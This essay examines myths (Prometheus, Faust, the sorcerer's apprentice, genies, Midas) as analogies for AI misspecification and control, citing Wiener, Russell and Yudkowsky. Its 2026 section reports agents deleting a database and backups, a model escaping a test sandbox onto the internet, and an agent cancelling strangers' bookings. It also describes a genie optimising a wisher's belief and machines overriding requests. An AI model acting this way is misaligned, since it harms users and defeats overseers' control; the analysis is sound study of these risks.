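# Faust, Prometheus, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie as myths for artificial intelligence

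## The stories and how they work as analogies

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often explain its dangers, and sometimes its promise, with a handful of old stories. Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to mankind. Faust promises his soul to a devil in return for knowledge and power. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. A genie or a charm grants a wish in a way that ruins the wisher. Pandora opens a jar (a box, in most modern tellings) and lets out troubles that nobody can put back. The habit is nearly as old as the field, and in 1964 the mathematician Norbert Wiener retold several such stories as warnings about automation in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on machines and religion.

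The versions most people remember differ a good deal from the texts they come from. Goethe's Faust ends up in heaven. In the oldest version of her story, Pandora is not curious, and the oldest version of the sorcerer's apprentice appears in a satire on people who believe such tales. To call AI a Faustian bargain is to make a claim about who knew the consequences and who suffers them, and that claim changes with the version.

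A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. In training by reward, developers score what a system does and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Wiener described the basic idea when he defined a system as learning if it changes how it responds so as to do better by a fixed criterion of merit. His example was a checkers program, where the criterion is winning, but for most other tasks the criterion is a proxy for what people want.

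### Stolen fire and the jar

The oldest surviving versions of the Prometheus story are two by the Greek poet Hesiod, who lived around 700 BCE. In *Theogony*, gods and men meet at Mecone to settle a dispute, and Prometheus carves an ox and covers the bones with shining fat so that Zeus will choose the worse portion. Zeus sees through the trick but takes the bones anyway, and in anger he withholds fire from men. Prometheus then steals it in a hollow fennel stalk. Zeus chains him up and sends an eagle to eat his liver, which grows back every night until Heracles, with Zeus's consent, kills the eagle and frees him.

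Pandora's jar appears in the other telling, Hesiod's *Works and Days*. Zeus announces that men will get an evil thing as "the price for fire", and that they will embrace it gladly. Hephaestus moulds a woman, Pandora, out of earth and water, the other gods dress her and give her skills, and Hermes gives her lies and a deceitful nature. Zeus sends her to Prometheus's brother, Epimetheus, who accepts her even though Prometheus has warned him never to take a gift from Zeus. He understands his mistake only afterwards. She lifts the lid off a great jar, and plagues scatter over land and sea. Only Hope stays inside, under the rim, because Zeus wills it. Hesiod does not say that she acted out of curiosity. The box is a later addition that scholars usually attribute to Erasmus, who in the sixteenth century translated the Greek word for a storage jar with a Latin word for a small box.

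*Prometheus Bound*, traditionally attributed to Aeschylus though many scholars doubt he wrote it, tells the story from Prometheus's side. Zeus is a new tyrant who means to wipe out the human race and replace it with another, and only Prometheus opposes him. Prometheus gives people fire and plants "blind hopes" in them so that they stop foreseeing their deaths. Hope, the one thing that stayed in the jar in Hesiod's version, is here a gift. Prometheus says he also taught people numbers, writing, sailing, the yoking of animals, the risings of the stars, medicine and the reading of omens. He admits that he erred "of my own will", though he had not expected so harsh a penalty.

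Plato's version of the Prometheus story deserves more use in writing on technology than it gets. In *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras, a paid teacher, tells it to persuade Socrates that civic virtue can be taught. Epimetheus gives claws, hides and speed to the animals and has nothing left for humans, so Prometheus steals fire and the practical crafts for them. Humans can now build houses and feed themselves, but they still lack the art of living together, because Zeus keeps it in a citadel that Prometheus cannot enter. They build cities for protection against wild beasts, but they wrong one another, scatter and begin to die out. Zeus then sends Hermes with two more gifts, *aidōs* (translated as respect, reverence or shame) and *dikē* (right or justice). Hermes asks whether to give them to a few specialists, as with medicine. Zeus tells him to give them to everybody, since cities cannot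 exist if only a few share in them, and to put to death anyone who cannot share in them.

The study *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules* calls Zeus the "apparent hero" of this telling. The theft causes trouble only because it gives people technical skill without the means to govern its use.

### Faust's contract and Faust's bet

A real Faust worked in Germany as a travelling magician and astrologer in the early sixteenth century, and stories gathered around him after his death. In 1587 the Frankfurt printer Johann Spies published an anonymous chapbook (a cheap popular book) about him, the *Historia von D. Johann Fausten*. The book's Faust is a theologian who wants to search out everything in heaven and on earth. He conjures up a spirit, Mephostophiles, and signs a contract in his own blood that gives him the spirit's service for twenty-four years, after which the devil may have him, body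 and soul. He spends the time on asking about hell and the stars, and on travel, pranks and women. At the end the devil kills him, and his students find his remains in the morning.

Christopher Marlowe turned this story into a play, *Doctor Faustus*, around 1590. He kept the contract and its twenty-four-year term, and his Faustus is clearly warned of the consequences. Mephistopheles himself describes hell to him and begs him to drop the idea, and a good angel and an old man urge him to repent. Faustus also has less control than he thinks. He believes that his spell forced the devil to appear, but Mephistopheles tells him that he came because he heard a man cursing God and hoped to win a soul, and that he takes his orders from Lucifer.

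Goethe published the first part of his *Faust* in 1808 and finished the second shortly before his death in 1832. Mephistopheles, a devil, has God's permission to tempt Faust, and the two make a bet. Mephistopheles will serve Faust, and wins him if Faust ever finds a moment so good that he asks it to stay. Most of the harm falls on other people. Gretchen, the young woman Faust seduces in Part One, loses her mother, her brother, her child and her life. In Part Two an aged Faust is reclaiming land from the sea and wants an old couple off a hill nearby. He tells Mephistopheles to move them to a new home, but Mephistopheles and his men burn down the cottage and the couple die. Faust protests that he wanted an exchange, not robbery, a complaint similar to those of people in the wish stories. Soon afterwards he asks the moment to stay, or at least says that he might one day do so. Angels still carry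 his soul to heaven because he never stopped striving.

The phrase "Faustian bargain" fits the chapbook and Marlowe's play. It fits Goethe's Faust, the most famous version, less well, because he neither sells his soul outright nor loses it.

### The servant that carries water

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice is much older than that of Faust. In Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus* ("The Lover of Lies, or the Doubter"), an old man called Eucrates tells his guests about travelling in Egypt with a holy man, Pancrates. Pancrates could dress a broom or a pestle in clothes, speak a spell, and have it fetch water and cook. He shared all his secrets except that one. Eucrates hid in a dark corner, overheard the three-syllable spell, and tried it on a pestle the next day. The pestle filled the pitcher, but it kept fetching water when he told it to stop. He cut it in two with an axe and then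 had two water-carriers. Pancrates came back, turned them into wood, and left Eucrates for good. Eucrates tells his guests that he can still bring a pestle to life, but that this is "only half the process", since he never learned to turn one back.

Lucian's story is at least partly a joke. Harland, in *Egyptian wisdom*, dates the satire to about the 160s CE and thinks the journey probably spoofs tales of young men who travel abroad for secret knowledge. Lucian's sceptic, Tychiades, tells the old men to stop frightening the children. In a similar but grimmer story from the Buddhist Jātaka tales, a pupil learns the spell for waking the dead but not the one that reverses it. He tries the spell on a dead tiger, which kills him.

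In Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling*, the boy knows the stopping word but forgets it, whereas Eucrates never had it. This difference matters for any comparison with machines. The boy waits until the old sorcerer is out, decides that he can work wonders too, and sends the broom to the river to fill a bath. When the bath is full he can't remember the word. He calls the broom spiteful, a goblin, a creature from hell, and sees a dreadful look on its face. The reader, though, sees a broom doing exactly what the boy told it to do. He splits it with an axe, which makes two brooms. He then cries out for his master, in lines that German speakers still quote about any helper who gets out of hand. The master sends the brooms back to their corner with a few words and adds that only he may call them up.

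The apprentice's laziness comes from later retellings. In Wiener's version, the sorcerer has ordered the boy to fill the water butt, and the boy has the "laziness which is the true mother of invention". Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) sets the tale to Paul Dukas's 1897 orchestral piece. Mickey Mouse is tired of hauling buckets, so he puts on the sorcerer's hat and starts the broom. He falls asleep, dreams that he commands the stars, and wakes in a flood. He chops the broom to bits, and every splinter grows into another broom.

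An English folk tale, "The Master and his Pupil", combines the apprentice's story with those about summoning devils. The folklorist Joseph Jacobs printed it in 1890 from a northern English collection. A foolish pupil finds his master's book of spells open and reads from it. Beelzebub appears and threatens to strangle him unless he sets a task. The pupil tells him to water a flower. Beelzebub brings water by the barrel and will not stop, and the boy does not know the words to send him away. The water has reached the boy's chin when the master remembers that he left the book unlocked and comes back. The narrator says it would otherwise have drowned all Yorkshire. The plot follows Lucian's except for the axe. But this servant has a mind and a bad character, and someone who saw only the flood could not easily tell which kind of servant had caused it.

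### Wishes

The tale of the fisherman and the jinni (the Arabic word behind the English "genie") belongs to the oldest part of the *Thousand and One Nights*. In Wiener's summary, a fisherman pulls up a jar bearing King Solomon's seal and breaks the seal, releasing a jinni whom Solomon had imprisoned. The jinni had once meant to make its rescuer rich, but after ages of waiting it has sworn to kill him. The fisherman plays on its vanity, gets it to show how such a large being could fit into the small jar, and puts the lid back on. Wiener's summary ends with the jar back in the sea. In the *Nights* the story continues. The jinni begs and swears an oath, the fisherman lets it out again, and it keeps its word and makes him rich.

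Nobody in this tale makes a wish that goes wrong. The obedient genie who grants requests comes from "Aladdin", which the French translator Antoine Galland added to the *Nights* in the early eighteenth century after hearing it from a Syrian storyteller, Hanna Diyab. The genie who grants a request word for word and ignores what the asker meant owes more to stories that have no genie.

The story of Midas is the best known. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Bacchus offers King Midas any reward he likes in return for a kindness, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Bacchus grants the wish, though he is sorry that Midas did not choose better. The king's bread hardens in his hands and his wine turns to molten gold. When he begs for release, Bacchus willingly sends him to wash in a river. Nathaniel Hawthorne added the daughter who turns into a golden statue in the early 1850s.

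W. W. Jacobs wrote the harshest version, "The Monkey's Paw", published in his 1902 collection *The Lady of the Barge*. A soldier back from India shows the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes. He tries to burn it, but Mr White keeps it. Mr White is not greedy, and in the Project Gutenberg text he says, "It seems to me I've got all I want". His son Herbert suggests wishing for two hundred pounds, enough to clear the debt on the house. Machinery at the factory then kills Herbert, and his employers pay two hundred pounds in compensation. Mrs White makes her husband wish their son alive again. Something that Jacobs never shows knocks at the door at night, and Mr White uses the last wish before his wife can open it.

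In the story, a holy man put the spell on the monkey's paw to teach people not to meddle with fate, and the wishes go badly because he meant them to. Wiener treats the paw roughly as a simple mechanism that takes the words at face value, and it is easy to remember it that way.

### What an analogy carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of analogy in a 1983 paper on structure mapping. She argued that people match the parts of one situation with the parts of another and carry over the relations between them, but leave behind most properties of the parts. When people compare an atom with the solar system, for example, they match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electrons and attracts them, but not that it is yellow. Likewise, people who compare an AI agent with the sorcerer's apprentice's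 broom don't think the agent is made of wood. Gentner also held that people favour relations that are connected to each other, especially as cause and effect. This makes analogies useful for prediction, because if the first links of a causal chain hold in the new case, there is some reason to look for the rest.

In Goethe's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the apprentice corresponds to a developer and the broom to an AI agent. Three relations seem worth carrying over: starting the servant takes less knowledge than stopping it, the servant continues its task after the result has become harmful, and force used in ignorance makes things worse. The river and the rags have no counterpart. The old sorcerer may not have one either, which is awkward because the happy ending depends on him.

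In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the analogies used in scientific models into three parts. The positive analogy covers what the two things share, the negative analogy covers where they differ, and the neutral analogy covers what nobody has checked yet. For AI and the old stories, the neutral part is large and includes most of what people argue about. For example, finding out whether an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop requires experiments on agents, not a closer reading of Goethe.

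Wiener knew he was doing some "violence" to his material by forcing it into an engineer's frame. He defended analogies between machines and living things by arguing that rejecting one without proof is as dangerous as asserting one on thin evidence. That seems right as advice on what to investigate, but it is a weak reason to believe a conclusion, because a good story fits many things. In 1848, for example, Marx and Engels compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who could no longer control the powers he had called up, and they were thinking about markets and factories.

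An analogy can also go wrong unnoticed when its parts change roles partway through. The World Economic Forum's 2018 essay *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* reads Hesiod well in several respects, noting that the gods built Pandora for a purpose and that her innocent curiosity is a modern invention. But at the start Pandora is the AI, a "seductive AI fembot", and by the end the AI is the sealed jar, because nobody can see inside it. The first mapping implies that we should refuse the gift, and the second that we should not open it. The essay also calls people who urge caution about AI "Prometheans", after Prometheus and his foresight. In Hesiod, though, Prometheus also stole the fire, and Pandora was the punishment for the theft.

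The table puts the same questions to each story, so that such switches are easier to spot.

| Story | Who starts it | The fault | Does the power have a will of its own? | Who could stop it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus and Pandora (Hesiod) | Prometheus, then Zeus in revenge | Trickery and theft; Epimetheus ignores a warning | Fire does not; Pandora does, by design | Epimetheus, by refusing the gift | Prometheus and all mankind |
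| *Prometheus Bound* | Prometheus | Open defiance, out of pity | No | Zeus | Prometheus |
| *Protagoras* | Epimetheus, by bad planning, then Prometheus | Craft without civic skill | No; people harm each other | Zeus, by adding respect and right | Mankind, until Zeus steps in; Prometheus stands trial |
| Faust (1587, Marlowe) | Faust | Ambition | Yes, and it wants his soul | Faust, by repenting | Faust |
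| Faust (Goethe) | Mephistopheles and Faust, with God's leave | Restless ambition | Yes | God; Faust, by giving up the devil's help | Gretchen, her family, the old couple |
| Apprentice (Lucian) | Eucrates | Eavesdropping; he has half the spell | No | Pancrates | Eucrates, who loses his teacher |
| Apprentice (Goethe) | The apprentice | Ambition, then a lapse of memory | The boy thinks so; the broom only carries water | The old sorcerer | The apprentice, with a fright and a wet house |
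| Apprentice (*Fantasia*) | Mickey Mouse | Laziness | No | The sorcerer | Mickey, briefly |
| "The Master and his Pupil" | The pupil; the master left the book open | Meddling | Yes, it is Beelzebub | The master | The pupil, very nearly |
| Fisherman and jinni | The fisherman | None; an accident | Yes, and it is angry | The fisherman, by a trick | Nobody |
| Midas (Ovid) | Midas | Greed | No | Bacchus | Midas |
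| "The Monkey's Paw" | Mr White, at his son's suggestion | A modest wish | Unclear; its maker meant harm | Nobody, once the wish is out | Herbert |

The stories differ most in their main characters' faults. Faust is ambitious, Midas is greedy and Mickey is lazy, while Mr White asks for enough money to clear a debt and the fisherman is only doing his job. At least the last two stories don't fit a summary of the group as tales of overreaching.

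Whether the power has a will matters because the remedies differ. A clearer order and a word that ends the job would help with the pestle, which has no aims. They would not be enough with the jinni, which already understands what the fisherman wants. The fisherman controls it with a lid and, in the full tale, an oath. A writer who switches from the broom to the demon without saying so is now describing a different problem.

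In most of these stories, someone more powerful, such as Zeus, Bacchus or the returning sorcerer, rescues the person in trouble. Only the fisherman saves himself, and he can do so only because the jinni is vain. If the engineers who build frontier models resemble the old sorcerer, Goethe's ballad is fairly reassuring, and its lesson is to keep beginners away from the spells. If they resemble the apprentice, they have no sorcerer to call for help. Much of the disagreement over these analogies is about which of the two the engineers resemble, which the ballad cannot settle.

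People who speak of a Faustian bargain most often overlook the last column, which shows who suffers the consequences. Marlowe's Faustus suffers for a pact he signed himself, but Herbert White and Gretchen suffer for what someone else started, as do Hesiod's men, who had no part in Prometheus's carving of the ox.

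## The genie and the badly stated wish

Mr White asks the monkey's paw for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Many people who worry about AI find this kind of story the most useful, because the wish can go wrong even if the person making it is neither wicked nor proud. White had limits in mind that he didn't think to state, such as his son staying alive. A literal genie, which grants the words of a request and ignores what the asker meant, does harm simply by obeying. The matching fault in a machine is a misspecified goal, which produces something its author did not want when the machine pursues it exactly as stated.

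### Victory on points

Wiener concluded from the tales that magic is "singularly literal-minded". It grants a wish as worded, even when the wording is foolish or differs from what the wisher meant, and he expected machines that learn to do the same. A programmer who sets a machine to win a game will get victory, if he gets anything, and the machine's play will take account of nothing except victory under the rules. In a war game with a conventional definition of victory, the winning policy may include exterminating the machine's own side, and the only protection is to include survival in the definition.

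Wiener was thinking of nuclear war. He knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with the idea of letting learning machines choose the moment to launch nuclear weapons. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) had already explained why such a machine could not learn from real wars: fighting enough of them to train it would probably leave nobody alive. It would have to learn from a war game, and if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, it might produce "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

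Wiener also distrusted the people who would write the rules. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so every estimate of the damage was guesswork, and those who guessed low could pose as patriots and keep their budgets. The game's errors would therefore tend to make victory look less destructive than it would be. Unlike Mr White's wish, this one goes wrong partly because of the interests of the people who word it.

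The 1960 article also describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. A vast stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener draws a general rule from such cases: when two agencies foreign to each other work together, and one has told the other only part of the purpose, the results will disappoint. His warning applies to machines that we cannot effectively interrupt because they act too fast and irrevocably. If we use such a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

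Half a century later the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the same point a mathematical form in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his response to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* on the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. Russell calls this the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

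A small example shows why the values become extreme. Suppose a program divides a hundred hectares between wheat and woodland, and its objective counts only tonnes of wheat. Each hectare of trees reduces the harvest and adds nothing to the objective, so the best plan has no reason to keep even one. Russell says "often" because a variable that doesn't compete with the objective for anything may well stay where it was. In Wiener's examples the variables do compete, because a factory can make more bottles by tying up more money in stock, and an army can gain ground by sacrificing more of its own soldiers.

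The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, illustrates what Russell calls "the old King Midas problem" with a household robot. Its owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the cat. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* classes Midas, the apprentice, literal genies and some golems as examples of "outer misalignment", the researchers' term for a system whose stated objective is itself wrong.

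Wiener argued that for most of history, incomplete statements of what people wanted did only limited harm because people could not do very much. If he was right, the same request can become more dangerous when someone gives it to something more capable.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that wording the wish better will not work. His *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary pocket device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine. Its owner specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome happens.

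The owner can also express degrees of preference. He assigns each outcome a reset probability, *r*, which makes its final probability proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by (1 − *r*). With a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin lands tails 99 times for every time it lands heads. To get as much as possible from a mysterious machine that dispenses money, the owner can make *r* fall slightly as the payout rises, without knowing the maximum payout. The device does not think or hold a grudge against anyone.

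The owner's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and he uses a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph for its scanners to identify her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far and fast from the building. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why the device produces this rather than a rescue by a fireman, but the reason follows from the formula. A gas explosion in a burning building is not very unlikely, and it moves her further than a fireman could in the same time.

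The device has an Emergency Regret Button. Every setting includes a huge penalty for outcomes in which the owner presses it, which should rule out anything that would upset him enough to do so. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. An outcome avoids the penalty whenever he doesn't press the button, even if the reason is that he can't.

If he had forbidden explosions by penalising any outcome that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume, his mother could instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky then drafts a wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to write wishes without loopholes. The wish defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half his genes. It requires her to be outside the building and rules out three ways of getting her there that somebody has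 already thought of: an explosion, the walls crumbling so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until the fire is over and a rescue worker can bring out the body.

People do not think of the terrible ways a wish could be granted, so the wish sounds much safer to the person making it than it is. A neighbour who heard the cry for help might come running or might pretend not to hear, but it wouldn't occur to him to blow up the house. Yudkowsky gives a real example from biology. Some early biologists, considering only the solutions they would have used themselves, held that if selection favoured small groups, animals would evolve to restrain their own breeding. When experimenters selected for small groups in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

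The owner asked for distance from the burning building, but he wanted his mother to live. He would also rather she came out unburned and not terrified. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he'd prefer to avoid it, but he would not accept the death of another person. He might or might not accept the death of a convicted murderer, or of two. Yudkowsky writes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that all the judgements one person would make have some finite description, but it is long, and nobody can tell in advance which part of it a given way of saving her will involve.

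He sorts genies into three kinds on this basis: those to whom you can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should ...", those for which no wish is safe, and those that aren't very powerful or intelligent. The Outcome Pump is of the second kind. The only safe genie of any power is one that shares all your criteria of judgement, and you can just let it act without making a wish.

The argument seems strong against the plan of listing exceptions, but the story does not establish that a safe genie must share the wisher's values. A genie with no views of its own about mothers or dogs would also be safe if its only aim was to do what the wisher would endorse and it was good at working out what that was. The wish would not have to spell out the whole of human morality, but the genie would still have to know it. The pump is also dangerous because it selects from all physically possible events,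 whereas a human rescuer picks from a short list of ordinary plans. A genie that kept to such a list might be safe even with quite a sloppy wish, though it would find nothing that people would not have found.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, saying that people had been misrepresenting it as a claim that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values. He points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and says his subject was the complexity of the goal developers must give a machine. A machine could understand what its owner would hate and still have no reason to avoid it. On this reading, an AI that accurately describes human wishes does not refute him, but evidence that it also acts on them would count against him.

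### Genies that check first

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "genie" as a technical term for one of several types of AI. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, "then pauses to await the next command". A sovereign acts in the world on its own, perhaps in pursuit of long-term aims. These types differ in how much say people keep, not in how literally they take commands. A genie in this sense can be literal, but Bostrom thinks it would be good if it tried to follow its owner's intentions rather than the exact words of the command.

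It is unclear whether oracles are safer than genies and sovereigns. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes genies and sovereigns as "obviously dangerous" and oracles as apparently more benign, then examines whether they really are. Bostrom also has doubts about the ranking. An oracle might shape its answers to push people towards its own agenda. The line between a genie and a sovereign is thin, and any of the types could more or less do the work of the others. With a genie, a great deal also depends on whoever gives the orders. Bostrom suggests that owners who mean to lock a genie up securely might do better to ask it for blueprints and not let it act at all.

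He also proposes a preview, in which the genie describes what it is going to do before it does it. This would probably prevent the Outcome Pump's plan with the gas main, since nobody would approve it. But *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives a good reason to doubt that a preview would catch subtler flaws. The future is too large to describe in full, so the genie has to summarise, and the asker will notice a subtle flaw only if the summary draws attention to it. The genie therefore has to suspect that the detail might matter. If it is wrong about what the asker values and doesn't know where, the preview will leave out the part he needed to see.

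Russell's own remedy starts from that suspicion. He wants machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, remain uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. To see how the uncertainty helps in the case of the robot and the cat, suppose that the family gains 10 points from dinner, loses 1,000 if a cat they love is cooked, and loses 1 from the bother of being asked. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that they love the cat. Cooking it without asking is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average. Asking first, and cooking only if they agree, is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1. Asking is therefore better whenever *p* is more than one in a thousand. A robot that is certain nobody minds will cook the cat without asking, because it values that at 10 points and asking first at 9.

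So the designers no longer have to write down that cats are precious, but they still have to make the robot uncertain about it. This is much easier, because building in broad doubt takes less knowledge than building in correct answers. If *p* is zero because nobody built in the possibility that people might have feelings about an animal in the kitchen, the robot is as confident as before and cooks the cat.

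Such a machine would sometimes refuse a clear request. In Russell's example, a well-designed machine might tell someone to tie his own shoelaces, as parents eventually do, because people do not want to become helpless in the long run. This genie departs from the words of the wish on purpose, as do the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, which protect people from themselves. A servant intelligent enough to understand what you meant can also disagree with you. Wiener described this difficulty in 1960 in terms of slavery. A master wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience are incompatible.

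A machine that learns what people want from their reactions may also learn the wrong thing. Wiener proposed something similar for automatic translation in 1964. Linguists could not write formal rules for a good translation, so he suggested that an expert translator correct the machine as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. He still wanted an expert in the office afterwards whose judgement people could trust. Developers now train language models partly on human ratings, and *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a formal model of AI governance, shows how this can go wrong. One of its genies, Westly, has learned to maximise the wisher's *belief* that the wish came true. Westly cannot observe whether it did, so the training favours whatever makes the wisher think so. The other genie, Eastly, is subject to audit and deliberates before granting, refusing or altering a wish. In the model, Eastly can do less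 long-term harm and still look less useful to the people making wishes. The paper presents Westly as an extreme case, not a real system, but he is a useful example of a genie who isn't literal. The words of the request hardly matter to him, so wording it more carefully would not help.

### Not knowing what one wants

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the wisher has a definite intent, which the wish fails to express. Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, doubted this in an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. He expected programming as people knew it to disappear. Users would state their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Many people now use AI much as he predicted, and he warned of three risks in doing so.

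One is the familiar risk of leaving the choice of means to a servant. The more methods the servant may use, the more likely we are to find out too late that it misinterpreted our goals, "perhaps even maliciously". Minsky's examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". Faust fits less well because his devil understands him very well, and the word "maliciously" seems meant to cover his case.

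Another risk is self-deception. People like to say that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. Minsky thought this wrongly assumed a pure inner self with unmixed wishes that merely has trouble communicating them. "We simply aren't made that way", he wrote. He thought the gravest risk was that we would build programs that make themselves ever more powerful, partly to spare ourselves the work of deciding what we want. He suggested that anyone given three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what they wanted most. A slight, careless design error could lead such powerful programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

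If Minsky is right, what people ask for can differ from what they want, but what they want is not fixed either. Ovid's Midas sincerely wanted gold until his bread went hard. Yudkowsky's finite description of everything a person would judge still makes sense, since a person would react somehow to each case, but the reactions may conflict or depend on the order of the cases. Russell's uncertain machine may be better placed because it can keep treating the question of what people want as open. But it would have to accept that watching more people will not settle some questions, and that somebody has to decide them.

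### Genies in 2026

In September 2026 the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan updated the story in *AIs as Modern Genies*, which begins with three incidents from that year. In April an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test, and the model broke out onto the open internet and into another company to get the answers. In August an agent was reported to have got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. In all three cases, they write, the AI completed its task in a way that went against its controllers' intentions.

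The gym class is close to a perfect monkey's paw. The user wanted a place and had no reason to add "without throwing anybody out", and strangers lost theirs. The other two cases fit less well. It is hard to think of a request that wiping out a database and its backups would literally fulfil, and the agent's behaviour sounds more like a bungled repair. In the hacking test, the developers had set the limit in the most concrete way available to them, by putting the model inside a closed environment, and the model got past it. A literal genie exploits what the wisher left unsaid, so a better wish does not obviously help when the limit was already there.

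Schneier and Raghavan write that kings, generals and chief executives were setting goals and being surprised by the results long before AI. Their best point is that with AI the wish comes true faster and fewer people have to agree to it first. An agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims could deny them all, whereas a claims department given the same order would include at least a few people who objected to doing that. Wiener had noticed in 1964 that some masters like a servant who doesn't object. The Slave of the Lamp, he wrote, never reproves his master, not even with a questioning glance. He suspected that such machines appealed to people partly because they let them shift responsibility for dangerous decisions elsewhere.

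Schneier and Raghavan add that AI systems do not yet understand the unstated context that makes a request sensible, and they propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what a person meant. The stories cannot show whether today's systems lack this understanding, which has to be tested by experiment.

They also call many other stories "types of genies": Midas, the golem of Prague, the apprentice's broom, and Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth and withers for ever. Wiener's 1960 article makes a similar but less justified grouping, listing the fisherman's jinni among the tales in which magic is literal-minded. The fisherman makes no wish, and the jinni has already sworn to kill him, so better wording would not have helped. Of Wiener's three examples, only the broom is literal without being malicious, since the monkey's paw was also made to do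 harm. Midas would have made the point better, but he is not on the list. Wiener's argument about machines does not depend on the jinni, but a reader who learned it from his examples could easily look for malice where he meant a badly chosen goal, or the other way round.

### One try or many

An engineer has good reason to find these stories unlike her job, because the wisher can't test a wish before it comes true. This holds even for the Whites, who get three wishes, and for Midas, who gets his cancelled. Mrs White's wish to have her son alive again is a patch, and the Whites apply it to the real world at once, in grief. Software developers try a program on a small case, read the output, change the goal and run it again, and they may lose an afternoon if it fails. Had the owner of the Outcome Pump first tried it with a shop dummy in a derelict house, he would have learned about the gas main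 before it mattered. Each of Yudkowsky's patches fails so terribly partly because it is tested on the man's mother, who is lost when it fails.

Wiener accepts most of this objection. He says that we normally get what we want by feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what we expected, and that "the feedback goes through us", so we can turn back in time. He worries most about cases where the route to the goal is indirect and nobody can tell how well it is going until the very end, because the feedback runs inside a machine that people cannot inspect. He writes that he would very much hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless there were a handle he could grab when he found himself heading for a tree.

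Whether the analogy holds therefore depends on the use. Nuclear war allows no rehearsal. The bottle factory is somewhere in between, because the unsold bottles were presumably piling up in the warehouse, where the owner could have seen them. Most chatbot requests are at the harmless end, since people read the answer before acting on it. Agents move tasks towards the other end. Schneier and Raghavan describe systems that hold real credentials and pursue a goal across many steps without checking back in, which is more or less what Wiener feared, on a smaller scale. The gym cancellations would have been easy to stop one step earlier.

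Testing has its own limit, which Wiener explains with fail-safe devices. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself of water instead of bursting when it breaks down, because she knows that pumps burst. This method is of very little use against a danger that nobody has recognised, and such dangers, he says, "do not bear a label on their face". Repeated trials remove only the failures they provoke. How many failures remain depends on how closely the trials resemble real use, and for the largest uses nobody can make the resemblance very close.

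The handle in Wiener's car also has to work when the driver reaches for it. Wiener seems to have thought of it as separate from the machine's purpose, like a brake lever. The Regret Button had the same function, but the Outcome Pump's settings affected whether the button was pressed, as they affected everything else, and the owner never reached it.

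## The sorcerer's apprentice and the servant that will not stop

The apprentice in Goethe's ballad orders a bath filled with water, which is what he wants until the bath is full. Midas's wish was wrong from the moment he made it, and only a different wish could have saved him. The apprentice could have been saved by including a stopping point in his order, or by giving a command to stop at the right moment. People who apply his story to AI mostly worry about whether anyone will be able to give that command in time, and whether the machine will respond to it.

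### Knowing too late

When Wiener brought up the apprentice in 1960, he was arguing that people may be too slow to stop a machine, although many assumed they could interfere at any moment because they had built it. His argument does not need the machine to be cleverer than people. He allowed that we may eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour. But within its limited range a machine acts much faster than a person, so people may work out how it did a job only long after it has finished, when their criticism can no longer change anything. In the same way, good brakes do not give a driver control if the car hits the wall before the driver can react.

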